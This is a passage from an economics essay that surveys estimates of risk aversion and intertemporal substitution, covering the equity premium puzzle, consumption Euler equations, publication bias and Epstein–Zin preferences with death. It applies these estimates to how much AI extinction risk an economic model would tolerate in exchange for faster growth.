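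The next table shows the safe rate and the premium. It assumes people are barely impatient, valuing next year's consumption at 99 per cent of this year's. The result for γ = 10 is Mehra and Prescott's, and the others come from the same formulas.

| γ | Safe interest rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 1.4% |
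| 20 | 11.0% | 2.8% |
| Observed, 1889–1978 | 0.8% | 6.2% |

Low values of γ best fit the observed interest rate, while high values best fit the observed premium. The value of 48 can match both only if people value consumption next year 55 per cent as much as consumption this year. Even then, a small change in γ would break the match, since raising it from 48 to 49 would lower the interest rate by about 4 percentage points.

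Weil (1989), in *The Equity Premium Puzzle and the Risk-Free Rate Puzzle*, gave the second problem its name. In his calculations a γ of about 20 was enough to fit the premium, but it implied a safe interest rate of at least 15 per cent. Giving risk aversion and the dislike of uneven consumption over time separate values did not help to explain the premium, because it depended almost entirely on risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 1 and a strong dislike of uneven consumption, his model gave a premium of 0.45 per cent and a safe rate above 20 per cent.

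*The Equity Premium* (Kocherlakota 1996) surveyed attempts to solve both puzzles and concluded that economists had several plausible explanations for the low safe rate but none for the size of the premium.

### Explanations that need a smaller γ

One possible explanation, proposed by Thomas Rietz in 1988, is that investors feared disasters that never happened in the United States during these years. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that consumption and share prices both halve while bills keep their value. If γ is 3.6, a dollar in the disaster year is worth 12 times as much as usual, and shares must pay about 6 per cent more than bills in ordinary years to make up for the risk. The fear of disaster also makes bills more attractive, which lowers the safe interest rate by more than enough to remove Weil's puzzle.

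Robert Barro revived the idea in 2006, using the wars and depressions of the twentieth century. He put the chance of a disaster at about 1.7 per cent a year and could account for most of the premium with a γ of 4.

The required γ depends on how likely disasters are, and heavily on how bad they are. In the simple example, γ would be 2.6 if the annual chance of disaster were 2 per cent and 4.6 if it were half a per cent. But if consumption and shares fell by a quarter instead of a half, γ would have to be 11. Weil found that only extreme catastrophes overturned his results, and he called them "somewhat absurd". Bills may also be unsafe in a disaster. In Mehra and Prescott's data, bills lost 5.8 per cent a year after inflation between 1939 and 1948, while shares gained 3.1 per cent.

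Another explanation is habit. People used to a certain standard of living may mind small losses a great deal, because these bring them close to the level they regard as normal. In one simple version, utility depends on consumption c minus a habit level x, and the aversion to small risks is γ/(1 − x/c). If the habit is 80 per cent of consumption, a person with a γ of 2 treats small gambles as if γ were 10. For the same person to have an aversion of 48, the habit would have to be 96 per cent of consumption.

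Campbell and John Cochrane built a habit model with an underlying γ of 2. In a recession, consumption falls towards the habit and investors become more afraid of risk, which can also explain why share prices swing so much. Mehra and Prescott doubt that people's attitudes to risk change that much. They also point out that habit models still require an implausibly strong aversion to small risks, even though γ itself is low.

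Average consumption may also be the wrong thing to measure. Gregory Mankiw and Stephen Zeldes found in 1991 that only about a quarter of American families owned shares, and that these families' consumption was more volatile and moved more closely with the market than other families' did. The γ that fits the premium is inversely proportional to the covariance between consumption and stock returns, so if shareholders' consumption had three times the covariance of the average, the post-war figure of 210 would become 70. Mankiw and Zeldes concluded that this explained only part of the premium.

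Total consumption also understates the risks that individuals face. It falls only slightly in a recession, but some people lose their jobs and can't buy full insurance against that. In a model by George Constantinides and Darrell Duffie, investors demand a premium on shares because shares do badly in the same recessions. Weil thought uninsured risks like these were the most promising explanation for both puzzles.

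Alternatively, the premium for risk may be much smaller than it looks. In *Average debt and equity returns*, Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott allowed for taxes, regulation and the cost of holding a diversified portfolio, and compared shares with long-term debt instead of bills. After these adjustments, shares returned a little under 5 per cent in peacetime during the twentieth century, and debt returned almost 4 per cent. A premium below 1 per cent requires a γ of no more than about 8 in the model where shares are a claim on all consumption, and a safe rate near 4 per cent fits a γ of about 2. On this account, most of the premium reflects tax law and trading costs, so it is weak evidence about utility.

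More than one of these explanations could be true, and there are others, such as long-run risk models, in which investors fear small but lasting changes in growth. All of them weaken the case for estimating γ directly from share returns. Mehra and Prescott compare that method to measuring gravity by dropping a feather from the Leaning Tower of Pisa and assuming there is no air.

### From share returns to AI risk

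If γ were 10, Jones's model would justify an extinction risk of only about one in 700 for an AI that raised growth to 10 per cent and brought no other benefit. If γ were 48, the acceptable risk would be about one in 17,000.

But the stock data come from years in which consumption rose or fell by a few per cent, whereas the AI decision may involve a fifty-fold rise. Campbell notes that people's judgements about their own risk aversion vary with the size of the gamble, as in the survey by Kimball and colleagues, and takes this as a sign that the CRRA formula may be too simple.

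Two people who demand nearly the same equity premium can accept very different risks of extinction. Suppose Ann has CRRA utility with a γ of 10, while Bob has logarithmic utility (γ = 1), but only over consumption above a habit equal to 90 per cent of his current consumption. Both have a risk aversion of 10 towards small changes, so they would hold nearly the same shares and demand nearly the same premium. Now suppose they could raise everyone's consumption fifty-fold at once by accepting some risk of extinction, and that consumption would otherwise not grow. If each of them values a year of life at six years of consumption, Ann would accept a 1.8 per cent risk. Bob would accept about 6 per cent if his habit rose along with his consumption and 9 per cent if it stayed where it was.

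Ann's utility has a ceiling and Bob's does not, but their responses to small risks would not reveal the difference. For infinite consumption, Ann would accept a risk of only 1.8 per cent, while Bob would accept any risk short of certainty. Share returns therefore cannot settle whether utility is bounded. If people really were this averse to small losses, share returns would provide some evidence about how much risk they would accept for a fifty-fold rise in consumption. Bob would accept far less than the 39 per cent that someone with plain logarithmic utility would, because a dollar is worth so much to him today that even a fifty-fold rise is worth only a modest amount to him compared with his life.

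If fear of disasters explains the premium, γ is more like 3 or 4, and Jones's equation gives a tolerable risk of between 1 and 2 per cent. This γ is more believable, but it measures how much more a dollar matters when people lose half of what they have, while the AI decision depends on how much less it matters when they have several times more than today. The two could differ, since a person might be desperate to avoid poverty and still get a lot out of becoming rich.

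Economists also cannot infer from the premium how much investors fear extinction itself. Nobody would be left to spend the money from shares or bills, so the risk of extinction gives investors no reason to prefer one to the other. In the pricing formula, a yearly risk of extinction works like extra impatience, raising the return people demand on both assets and leaving the gap between them almost unchanged.

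Interest rates are more directly relevant to AI, because they depend on how much growth people expect. In the formula for the safe rate, each additional percentage point of expected growth adds γ points to the interest rate. Mehra and Prescott observe that South Korea grew much faster than the United States throughout the 1980s, yet its real interest rates were not noticeably higher. If a country grows five points faster, its interest rate should be about 50 points higher with a γ of 10, and 10 points higher with a γ of 2. The comparison is crude, partly because the Korean government controlled many interest rates, but a gap of 50 points would have been easy to see.

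## How consumption growth responds to interest rates

The comparison with South Korea used growth to infer what interest rate should go with it. Economists usually do the reverse and measure how much faster consumption grew in periods, or for households, with a higher real interest rate. This response is ψ, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, and under CRRA utility γ is 1/ψ. Estimates of ψ run from below zero to about 2, so the implied γ can be above or below 1.

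A saver who spends a dollar less this year has a dollar plus interest to spend next year. She goes on saving until the two are worth the same to her. If the interest rate rises by one percentage point, a dollar saved buys about 1 per cent more next year, so she moves spending into next year until marginal utility there has fallen by a further 1 per cent, which takes 1/γ points of extra growth. This gives the equation that most studies estimate:

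consumption growth = k + ψ × expected real interest rate + surprise

The constant k covers impatience and caution about the future, and the surprise is whatever people learn after making their plans.

A saver with γ = 2 who discounts next year by 1 per cent and faces no uncertainty plans for consumption growth of 1 per cent when the interest rate is 3 per cent, and 2 per cent when it is 5 per cent. An economist who saw only the interest rates and her spending would see growth rise by one point when the interest rate rose by two, estimate ψ at 0.5, and infer that γ is 2. The same rise in the interest rate would add only 0.2 points to growth if ψ were 0.1, and 4 points if ψ were 2.

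### Hall's estimates from national data

The most cited estimates come from Robert Hall's *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption* (1988), which compared growth in American spending per person on nondurable goods with the after-tax real returns on Treasury bills, savings accounts and shares. Averaged over five-year periods between 1921 and 1983, consumption growth stayed close to 3 per cent a year in all but three periods, while the real interest rate ranged from about −5 to +5 per cent. If ψ were 0.5, a ten-point change in the interest rate should have changed consumption growth by five points.

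To run the regressions, Hall needed the interest rate that people expected, which nobody records directly. For some estimates, he used a survey in which economists predicted each November what consumer prices and share prices would be the following June. For the others, he predicted real returns from earlier data. The table gives his main estimates, with ranges of 1.96 standard errors on either side.

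| Asset and data | Estimate of ψ | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, expected returns from the survey | 0.07 | −0.03 to 0.16 |
| Treasury bills, expected returns from the survey | 0.35 | −0.31 to 1.01 |
| Treasury bills, annual, 1924–40 and 1950–83 | −0.40 | −0.79 to −0.01 |
| Treasury bills, quarterly, post-war | 0.10 | −0.35 to 0.55 |
| Treasury bills, monthly, 1959–83 | −0.03 | −0.77 to 0.71 |
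| Shares, monthly, 1959–83 | 0.03 | −0.17 to 0.23 |

A negative ψ would mean that a higher return on saving makes people save less through the change in price alone. The theory rules this out, so Hall read the −0.40 only as a failure to find a positive effect. He concluded that ψ is unlikely to be much above 0.1, and elsewhere in the paper that it is probably not above 0.2. These limits imply a γ of at least 5 and perhaps 10 or more.

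The table supports this less firmly than his wording suggests. Only the share estimates are precise enough to exclude a ψ of 0.5 while allowing a small positive value. Three of the four Treasury bill estimates are compatible with a γ of 2, and the fourth has the wrong sign.

### Why national data can mislead

Hall showed that a technical choice can easily change estimates of ψ. Earlier researchers had found a ψ of around 1 in monthly data. Using a similar method, he got 0.98 for 1959 to 1978 and 0.48 when he added five more years. When he corrected for the way statisticians record consumption, the estimate fell to −0.03.

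The correction accounts for the averaging of spending over each year. Suppose people receive good news on 1 July and permanently raise their spending by 10 per cent. Average spending rises by 5 per cent that calendar year and by almost 5 per cent more the next, though nobody has planned any growth since July. If the same news also moved interest rates, last year's rates will seem to predict this year's growth. Hall therefore used only information from at least two years earlier to predict annual returns.

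Older information predicts interest rates less well, which worsens the problem of weak instruments. Instruments are the variables used for prediction, and they are weak when they predict badly. Weak instruments bias the estimate towards whatever correlation exists between surprises in interest rates and surprises in consumption, and they make the usual standard errors too small. Reversing the regression, to explain interest rates by consumption growth and estimate γ directly, makes the problem worse because consumption growth is even harder to predict. Campbell therefore recommended keeping consumption growth as the variable to be explained.

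National totals also combine people in different positions. Some families have no savings and cannot borrow, so they spend what they earn whatever the interest rate. Their spending is included in the total but reveals little about their preferences. If people with assets had a ψ of 0.4 and accounted for half of all consumption, and everyone else spent their income, the estimate of ψ from national data would be about 0.2. Changes in family size and age can also distort the totals.

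### Household studies

Vissing-Jorgensen (2002) used a survey of American households' spending to separate people who held assets from those who did not. She estimated ψ at 0.3 to 0.4 for stockholders and 0.8 to 1 for bondholders, and higher within each group for households with larger holdings. These estimates correspond to a γ of about 2.5 to 3.3 for stockholders and 1 to 1.25 for bondholders. They leave out people without assets, who are mostly poorer, though a decision about AI would affect them too.

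Her study still relied on changes in interest rates over time, and the events that move interest rates, such as recessions, also affect spending directly. Jonathan Gruber avoided this problem by using differences in taxes. If a bond pays 5 per cent, someone taxed at 20 per cent on interest keeps 4 per cent, and someone taxed at 40 per cent keeps 3. According to *Recitation 12*, teaching notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (Struyven, 2012), Gruber combined two decades of the same spending survey with a model of the American tax system. A household's income, and therefore its tax rate, depends partly on how much it likes to save, so he predicted each household's tax rate from characteristics such as age, education and state. He also allowed for the overall conditions of each year and for permanent differences between income groups. This left changes in state taxes that departed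 from the national trend, and changes in federal taxes that affected some income groups more than others.

Gruber's preferred estimates of ψ were around 2, which implies a γ of 0.5, but they were imprecise. The method also assumes that nothing else affected spending growth in the groups whose taxes changed most. That is hard to guarantee for the 1980s, when federal tax cuts favoured high earners and their incomes were growing quickly for other reasons.

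Best, Cloyne and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating the Elasticity of Intertemporal Substitution Using Mortgage Notches*, used British mortgages, where the interest rate on the whole loan jumps when the loan passes 60, 70, 75, 80 or 85 per cent of the value of the house. A family refinancing a £200,000 house that would otherwise borrow 82 per cent of its value must borrow £4,000 less to get the lower rate. If it has no other savings, it must spend £4,000 less now in exchange for lower payments later. The higher a family's ψ, the more spending it would give up now to get the lower rate.

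The data covered more than 550,000 refinanced mortgages from 2008 to 2014. Loans clustered just below each threshold and were scarce just above it. On average, borrowers who responded were willing to reduce their loans by almost 2 per cent of the house's value to get an interest rate a quarter of a percentage point lower. This implies a ψ of only about 0.1, ranging from 0.03 to 0.18 across the five thresholds. In a simulation with a ψ of 1, many borrowers reduced their loans past several thresholds, and almost all the remaining loans above 70 per cent of the house's value were exactly at a threshold.

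Inattention could also produce a weak response. About 30 per cent of the borrowers who would have been just above a threshold stayed there, although some of them could have saved around £3,000 in interest by paying £200 more. No sensible ψ explains that choice, so Best and colleagues treated this share of borrowers as unresponsive for other reasons and adjusted the estimate upwards to 0.1. Even if inattention explained every loan left in the gaps above the thresholds, ψ would be about 0.3 and γ a little over 3. A more detailed model with uncertain incomes, other savings and a separate parameter for risk aversion again gave a ψ just below 0.1.

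The tax and mortgage studies both avoid the main weakness of national data, yet one estimate of ψ is twenty times the other. The mortgage study is more convincing because its estimate is more precise and it measures inattention directly. But it covers only homeowners with mortgages in the years after a financial crisis, and a γ of 10 would bring back the risk-free rate puzzle.

### What publication bias does to the average

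Studies conflict so much that economists can find support for almost any value. Havranek (2013), in *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, lists twelve papers that assume values of ψ from 0.2 to 2, including the 1.5 common in models of share prices. Three of them cite Vissing-Jorgensen, to support values of 0.5, 1.5 and 2. Many other papers assume log utility, which makes ψ equal to 1.

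Havranek then collected 2,735 estimates from 169 published studies. Their mean is 0.5, which would make γ equal to 2. The mean is 0.8 for studies of household data and 0.9 for studies in the five leading economics journals. With these higher means, log utility looks like a reasonable approximation.

But published studies may not be a representative sample. Researchers who find a negative ψ have good reason to distrust it and try another method, while an implausibly large ψ is harder to recognize as wrong. If researchers discard the low estimates and keep the high ones, the published average will be too high.

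Comparing estimates with their standard errors can reveal selective reporting. If researchers reported every estimate, imprecise studies should miss the true value by more, but as often below as above, so estimates should not rise with their standard errors. Suppose instead that the true ψ is zero and journals want positive, statistically significant estimates, which must be about twice their standard errors. A study with a standard error of 0.1 then needs an estimate of 0.2, and one with a standard error of 0.5 needs an estimate of 1, so a line fitted to the published estimates would have a slope of about 2. Havranek found a slope of 2.1. His line implied that a perfectly precise study would find a ψ of 0.01, and he calculated that researchers may have left as many as three-quarters of all negative estimates unpublished.

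After this correction, the average ψ is about zero for national data, 0.2 for household data and 0.3 to 0.4 for people who hold assets. Havranek prefers a value of one-third, which implies a γ of 3. When he also adjusted for differences in method, the 95 per cent range for asset holders was −0.2 to 0.8, and he concluded that the published evidence does not support a ψ above 0.8.

The correction for publication bias could be too large. Studies that compare households, like Gruber's, are noisier than studies of national data. If they are also closer to the truth, noisy estimates would be higher even without publication bias. Havranek tested for this by comparing estimates within the same study and by controlling for 30 features of the data and methods, and the slope stayed near 2. But no correction can remove an error that all the studies share. The later and very precise mortgage study also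 points to a low value.

A companion paper by Havranek, Horvath and colleagues (2013), *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution*, used the same estimates to compare 104 countries. Before correction for publication bias, the mean estimate of ψ was 0.9 in Japan, 0.6 in the United States and 0.1 in Sweden. Allowing for differences in method, ψ was higher in richer countries and in countries where more people owned shares, with a difference of 0.24 for every ten percentage points of share ownership. Within countries, studies of rich households or asset holders found values 0.21 higher on average. One explanation is that poor people spend most of their money on necessities, which they cannot easily postpone. But Sweden is rich and has one of the lowest averages, and lower-income households in the British mortgage data had a slightly higher ψ.

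### Which side of 1

The table converts the estimates into γ and applies Jones's equation to an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent but brings no medical benefit.

| Evidence | ψ | γ = 1/ψ | Tolerable extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| British mortgages | 0.1 | 10 | 0.14% |
| Published studies, asset holders, corrected | 0.33 | 3 | 1.9% |
| American stockholders | 0.3–0.4 | 2.5–3.3 | 1.5–2.9% |
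| Published studies, uncorrected mean | 0.5 | 2 | 4.9% |
| American bondholders | 0.8–1 | 1–1.25 | 17–36% |
| American taxes on savings | 2 | 0.5 | Any risk short of certainty |

If ψ is below 1, utility has a ceiling and the tolerable risk is usually small. Above 1 the ceiling disappears, and in this equation any risk short of certain extinction becomes acceptable once ψ reaches 1.25. Most of the evidence puts ψ below 1, and correcting for publication bias lowers the estimates further. Even at Havranek's upper limit of 0.8, the tolerable risk would be 17 per cent, about half of what log utility allows.

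The strongest evidence for a higher ψ comes from the survey by Kimball and colleagues, whose median γ of 0.59 for choices about timing corresponds to a ψ of 1.7. People seem much more willing to shift spending between years when they compare two bills in an interview than when they manage their own money. Habit, inattention and commitments such as rent could hold down the response in real life, in which case market data understate ψ and overstate γ. However, the interview answers are hypothetical, and allowing for inattention did not bring the mortgage estimate anywhere near 1.

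If ψ does rise with income, a value below 1 today need not mean that utility has a ceiling, just as Bob's aversion to small risks did not. Suppose a person's utility is the logarithm of her consumption above a fixed subsistence level, and subsistence takes half of her spending. Her ψ is 0.5 today, but it would be 0.75 if her consumption doubled and 0.95 if it rose tenfold. She would accept a 28 per cent risk of extinction for the fifty-fold rise in consumption that Ann and Bob considered. Someone with CRRA utility and a γ of 2 would respond to interest rates today as she does, but would accept only a 14 per cent risk.

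Turning ψ into γ also assumes that the same parameter determines both willingness to shift consumption over time and aversion to risk, which Hall would not accept. Under that assumption, a ψ close to zero would imply almost infinite relative risk aversion, and he pointed out that people take far too many risks for that to be true. He regarded his estimates as evidence only about the timing of consumption.

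## Epstein–Zin preferences, which separate risk from timing

If Hall was right that the timing of consumption reveals nothing about attitudes to risk, economists need a utility function with separate parameters for timing and risk. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published one in 1989, and Weil developed a similar version at about the same time. It lets economists estimate ψ from savings data and γ from data on risk, without forcing γ to equal 1/ψ. The approach has become standard in finance, where γ is often set near 10. But the formula works poorly for death, so it is hard to apply the finance figures to a choice about extinction.

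### The formula

Epstein and Zin measure lifetime value, U, in units of consumption, so someone who is certain to consume 100 every year has a U of 100. For a person who consumes c this year,

M = (E[U_next^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

U = ((1−β) × c^(1−1/ψ) + β × M^(1−1/ψ))^(1/(1−1/ψ))

U_next is her lifetime value from next year onwards, which may depend on luck. M, the certainty equivalent, is the certain value she would accept in place of that gamble. Backus, Routledge and Zin (2005) explain in *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists* that the certainty equivalent of a certain value is that same value, so the gap between M and the average outcome measures how much value she would give up to avoid the risk. A higher γ pulls M towards the worst outcome. The lower line then combines M with this year's consumption. β is the weight she puts on the future, and ψ determines how much she minds a difference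 between now and later. When γ or ψ is exactly 1, logarithms replace the powers.

Suppose a person cares equally about this year and next year. If she will certainly consume 50 this year and 200 next year, only ψ affects how she values the plan. It is as good to her as consuming 80 in both years if ψ is 0.5, and 108 in both years if ψ is 1.5. If a coin toss instead decides whether she consumes 50 in both years or 200 in both years, only γ matters. The gamble is as good to her as a certain 80 in both years if γ is 2, and a certain 54 if γ is 10.

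Under CRRA utility, these answers have to match. Someone who values the gamble at 54 must also value the uneven plan at 54, even though the plan carries no risk. With Epstein–Zin preferences, she can have a γ of 10 and a ψ of 1.5, and so value the gamble at 54 and the uneven plan at 108. If γ equals 1/ψ, Epstein–Zin preferences lead to the same choices as CRRA utility.

For small risks, the two parameters hardly interact. *An Irrelevance Theorem for Risk Aversion and Time-Varying Risk* (2026) splits the condition for optimal saving in a two-period growth model into an intertemporal term, which contains ψ but not γ, and a risk term, which contains both. The risk term is proportional to the variance of consumption growth. If growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a year, γ is 10 and ψ is 1.5, the risk term is equivalent to only 0.06 of a percentage point on the interest rate.

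Separating the parameters also has the side effect that a person can care when she learns the outcome of a risk. Suppose the same person, with a γ of 10 and a ψ of 1.5, will consume 100 this year, and a coin toss will decide whether she consumes 50 or 200 next year. If the toss takes place next year, M is 54 and her lifetime value is 74.7. If it takes place now, her lifetime value becomes either 72 or 144, and the certainty equivalent of the two is 77.9. She would therefore give up about 4 per cent of her consumption to have the coin tossed early, even though she can't change her spending in response. After an early toss, her consumption is uneven across the two years but known, and she minds unevenness very little.

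Under Epstein–Zin preferences, people prefer to learn uncertain outcomes early when γ is greater than 1/ψ. Economists call this a preference for early resolution of uncertainty. When γ is less than 1/ψ, people prefer to find out late, and when the two are equal, they don't care when they find out.

### Long-run risk

Weil had found that separating the parameters did little to explain the equity premium. In 2004 Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron got a different result by assuming instead that expected growth drifts up and down, with each drift lasting for years.

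A typical monthly surprise moves consumption by about 0.8 per cent. A second kind of shock changes expected monthly growth by only 0.03 of a percentage point, which is almost undetectable in the data. But half of that change remains after 33 months, so the shock eventually raises or lowers consumption by about 1.6 per cent. Investors with a γ above 1/ψ strongly dislike uncertainty that takes this long to resolve, and they demand a large premium on shares that lose value when the long-run outlook worsens.

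Bansal and Yaron used a γ of 7.5 or 10, within Mehra and Prescott's limit, and a ψ of 1.5. The high ψ keeps the safe interest rate low. With growth of 1.8 per cent a year, the desire for smooth consumption adds 1.2 percentage points to the interest rate if ψ is 1.5, but 18 points under CRRA utility with a γ of 10.

In *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (2014), Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki objected that nobody had checked what these values imply about early resolution. For several models of growth, they calculated what share of her consumption, now and in every later period, a person would give up to learn next month everything about her future consumption. As in the coin toss, she can't use the information to change her plans.

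| Model of consumption growth | γ | ψ | Share of consumption given up to know early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth surprises that don't last | 10 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Growth surprises that don't last | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Long-run risk | 7.5 | 1.5 | 24% |
| Long-run risk | 10 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Rare disasters with a constant probability | 4 | 2 | 18% |
| Rare disasters with a slowly changing probability | 3 | 1 | 42% |

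Epstein and colleagues found it implausible that anyone would give up a quarter or more of their lifetime consumption for information they can't use. They admit that this is an appeal to introspection and that they knew of no market or experimental evidence on the strength of the preference. They argue that a wish to end anxiety can't justify the premium within the model, because anxiety would make people's willingness to bear a risk change as its date approached, which recursive preferences such as Epstein and Zin's rule out. There is also some evidence of the opposite preference, since many people choose not to learn the results of medical tests even when knowing would help them.

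Setting ψ close to 1/γ would remove the premium for early knowledge, but in Bansal and Yaron's model a ψ below 1 makes the safe interest rate too high or too volatile. This conflict arises because two parameters control three attitudes: to risk, to uneven consumption and to the timing of news. Stanca (2023) raises a related problem in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. He compares a single coin toss that fixes consumption in every future year with a new toss each year, and asks what people would pay to replace the first with the second. He concludes that the amount is unreasonably high with the usual finance parameters, and proposes a more flexible formula that fits the same behaviour with lower risk aversion.

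The evidence for a γ of 10 in this literature is indirect. The figure depends on slow movements in growth that are hard to detect, on a ψ well above the 0.8 that Havranek treats as an upper limit, and on a willingness to pay for early news that few people would say they have.

### Estimates that keep the two apart

Many other researchers have estimated γ separately from ψ. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, collected 1,021 estimates of γ from 92 studies. All the studies use the condition that a saver's last dollar should be worth the same to her whether she spends it or invests it. About nine-tenths of the estimates are based on Epstein–Zin preferences. After correcting for publication bias, Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova put the mean γ at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

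The correction makes a large difference. The discussion-paper version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (2022), reports uncorrected means of 7.5 in economics and 45 in finance. As with ψ, selective reporting of positive estimates pushes up the published average. The most precise estimates cluster around 1.

The corrected means are less certain than they look. Elminejad and colleagues sort studies by the journal that published them, which is a crude way to separate economics from finance. Most of their corrections also assume that, without publication bias, precise and imprecise studies would have the same average estimate, which may not hold when methods differ so much. A technique that doesn't need this assumption gives 0.4 for economics and 0.6 for finance. Their prediction of what an ideal study would find is 1.2 for economics, with a 95 per cent range of about −10 to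 13, and 7.2 for finance, with a range of about −4 to 18.

They also collected 446 values of γ that researchers had assumed in 200 published studies. The most common value was 10, and many of the studies simply cited Mehra and Prescott, who had proposed it as an upper limit.

Elminejad and colleagues warn against reading the mean γ of 1 in economics as support for log utility, because Havranek's corrected estimate of ψ is about one-third. A person with a γ of 1 and a ψ of one-third dislikes uneven consumption more than risk, and would rather learn outcomes late than early. Jones's equation takes only one of these parameters, and the tolerable risk of extinction is 36 per cent if we insert γ but 1.9 per cent if we insert 1/ψ.

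### Putting death into the formula

To choose between these answers, the model has to include the possibility of dying. Suppose everyone dies with probability δ, and that death has a value of zero. The certainty equivalent becomes

M = ((1−δ) × U^(1−γ) + δ × 0^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ))

If γ is below 1, the term for death is zero and M equals U multiplied by (1−δ)^(1/(1−γ)). If γ is above 1, the term for death is infinite, because it raises zero to a negative power, and M is zero for any positive δ. M is also zero when γ is exactly 1, because the logarithm of zero is negative infinity.

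Now suppose that success with AI would multiply lifetime value by ten. The planner accepts the gamble as long as ten times (1−δ)^(1/(1−γ)) is at least 1, which gives

δ* = 1 − 10^(−(1−γ))

The table shows the result, together with the same calculation for a doubling of lifetime value.

| γ | Lifetime value lost to a 1% risk of extinction | δ* if success doubles lifetime value | δ* if success multiplies it by 10 |
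|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 29% | 68% |
| 0.57 | 2.3% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.74 | 3.8% | 16% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9.6% | 7% | 21% |
| 1 or more | 100% | 0 | 0 |

If death has a value of zero, a planner with a γ of 1 or more would refuse a one-in-a-trillion risk of death even in exchange for infinite consumption. People accept small risks of death every time they cross a road, so under this assumption γ must be below 1.

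Córdoba and Ripoll (2013) use Epstein–Zin preferences in *Beyond Expected Utility in the Economics of Health and Longevity*. They set ψ at 0.8 and choose γ to match what Americans pay for small reductions in their risk of death. A value of a statistical life of $4.5 million gives a γ of 0.57, $9 million gives 0.74, and even $36 million gives only 0.85. One advantage is that life is worth living at any level of consumption, whereas the standard model needs the constant ū and so implies that people below some income would be better off dead. The later published article, *Risk Aversion and the Value of Life* (2017), makes the same case for these preferences.

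In this version of the model, γ determines how averse the planner is to the gamble, and ψ determines how much faster growth adds to lifetime value. With ordinary deaths left out and the future discounted at 2 per cent a year, raising growth from 2 to 10 per cent multiplies lifetime value by 1.9 if ψ is one-third, 3 if it is 0.5, about 10 if it is 0.8 and 55 if it is 1. If γ is 0.57, the tolerable risks are 24, 38, 64 and 82 per cent respectively. If ψ is 1.5, as in long-run risk models, lifetime value is infinite at any growth rate above 6 per cent, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

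These tolerances are far higher than Jones's for the same curvature, partly because a γ of 0.57 implies a lower value of life. Matching his value of six years of consumption would require a γ of about 0.83. The tolerable risk with ψ at 0.5 would then be 17 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent in his model. This difference comes from the treatment of death. Utility has a ceiling in Jones's model with a γ of 2, whereas in the Epstein–Zin version with death at zero, lifetime value has no ceiling and a γ below 1 does not impose one.

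Córdoba and Ripoll also use evidence about health to argue that γ is less than 1/ψ when the risk is death. Studies of Huntington's disease, which is inherited and fatal, find that many people at risk refuse the genetic test that would tell them whether they will get it. The formula predicts such refusals if γ is less than 1/ψ. Models of share prices need γ to be greater than 1/ψ, so Córdoba and Ripoll conclude that people are more averse to financial risks than to health risks, and they extend their model to allow for both. If they are right, no single γ can describe a person's attitude to a gamble with AI, which involves both a possible financial gain and a risk of death. But people might also refuse the test because of fear or stigma, which have nothing to do with the curvature of utility.

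### Where the formula breaks down

Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues (2020) argue in *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance* that neither way of putting death into Epstein–Zin preferences is satisfactory. When γ and ψ are both below 1, the case Córdoba and Ripoll prefer, people in the model make choices they would regret whatever happened.

In one of their examples, a person divides her wealth between this year and next year, and may die in between. She cares equally about both years and earns no interest. She would spend everything now if she knew she would die, and save half if she knew she would live, so saving more than half is a mistake in either case. But under the formula, with γ and ψ both at 0.5, she saves more as her chance of survival falls, and saves 91 per cent when that chance is only 10 per cent.

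The same flaw affects lifetime value. With these parameters, 2 per cent discounting and no growth, a constant 1 per cent risk of death each year would cut lifetime value by 99.5 per cent, and a slightly higher risk would cut it to zero. Real death rates exceed that level in middle age. Córdoba and Ripoll avoid the problem by adding a measure of health that changes with age, but Bommier and colleagues point out that better health makes people worse off in their model.

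Finance researchers usually set γ above 1, where giving death a value of zero would make any risk of death unacceptable. Most simplify the formula by dropping the term for death. Bommier and colleagues show that this is the same as giving death an infinitely high value, so people in the model would prefer to die whatever they consume. This gives absurd results for AI. With a γ of 10, a 10 per cent risk of extinction multiplies lifetime value by 0.9^(−1/9), raising it by 1.2 per cent, so the planner would pay to be exposed to the risk.

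Bommier and colleagues show that treating a long life as a bad outcome affects the results of savings models, even though nobody in those models chooses how likely they are to die. They consider someone who can put her savings into bonds, which her heirs inherit, or annuities, which pay more but stop when she dies. If she values life, her worst outcome is an early death. Greater risk aversion then makes her spend more while young and hold more bonds and fewer annuities, because early spending and a larger bequest make that outcome less bad. If the model treats a long life as the bad outcome, greater risk aversion has the opposite effect. A savings model that makes this mistake may therefore give a wrong estimate of γ.

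An obvious fix is to give death a value between zero and infinity, chosen to match what people pay for safety. With a γ of 10 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, death would have to be as good as living on 64 per cent of one's present consumption, or about $25,600 a year for the average American. Most of the world's people live on less, so the model would imply that they are better off dead.

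### Separating risk from the value of life

Bommier and colleagues propose a different formula, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1995 under the name of risk-sensitive preferences:

U = (1−β) × u(c) − (β/k) × log E[e^(−k × U_next)]

Here u(c) is the CRRA function from Jones's model, including the constant ū, but with a curvature of 1/ψ. Death has a value of zero, and ū is set so that the value of life matches what people's behaviour implies. The parameter k measures extra aversion to gambles, and as it approaches zero the formula reduces to the standard model. These preferences never favour an option that is worse in every possible outcome. Earlier work by Bommier and co-authors showed that no other preferences in the same broad family can do this while separating risk from timing. A drawback is that any k above zero also makes people prefer to learn outcomes early.

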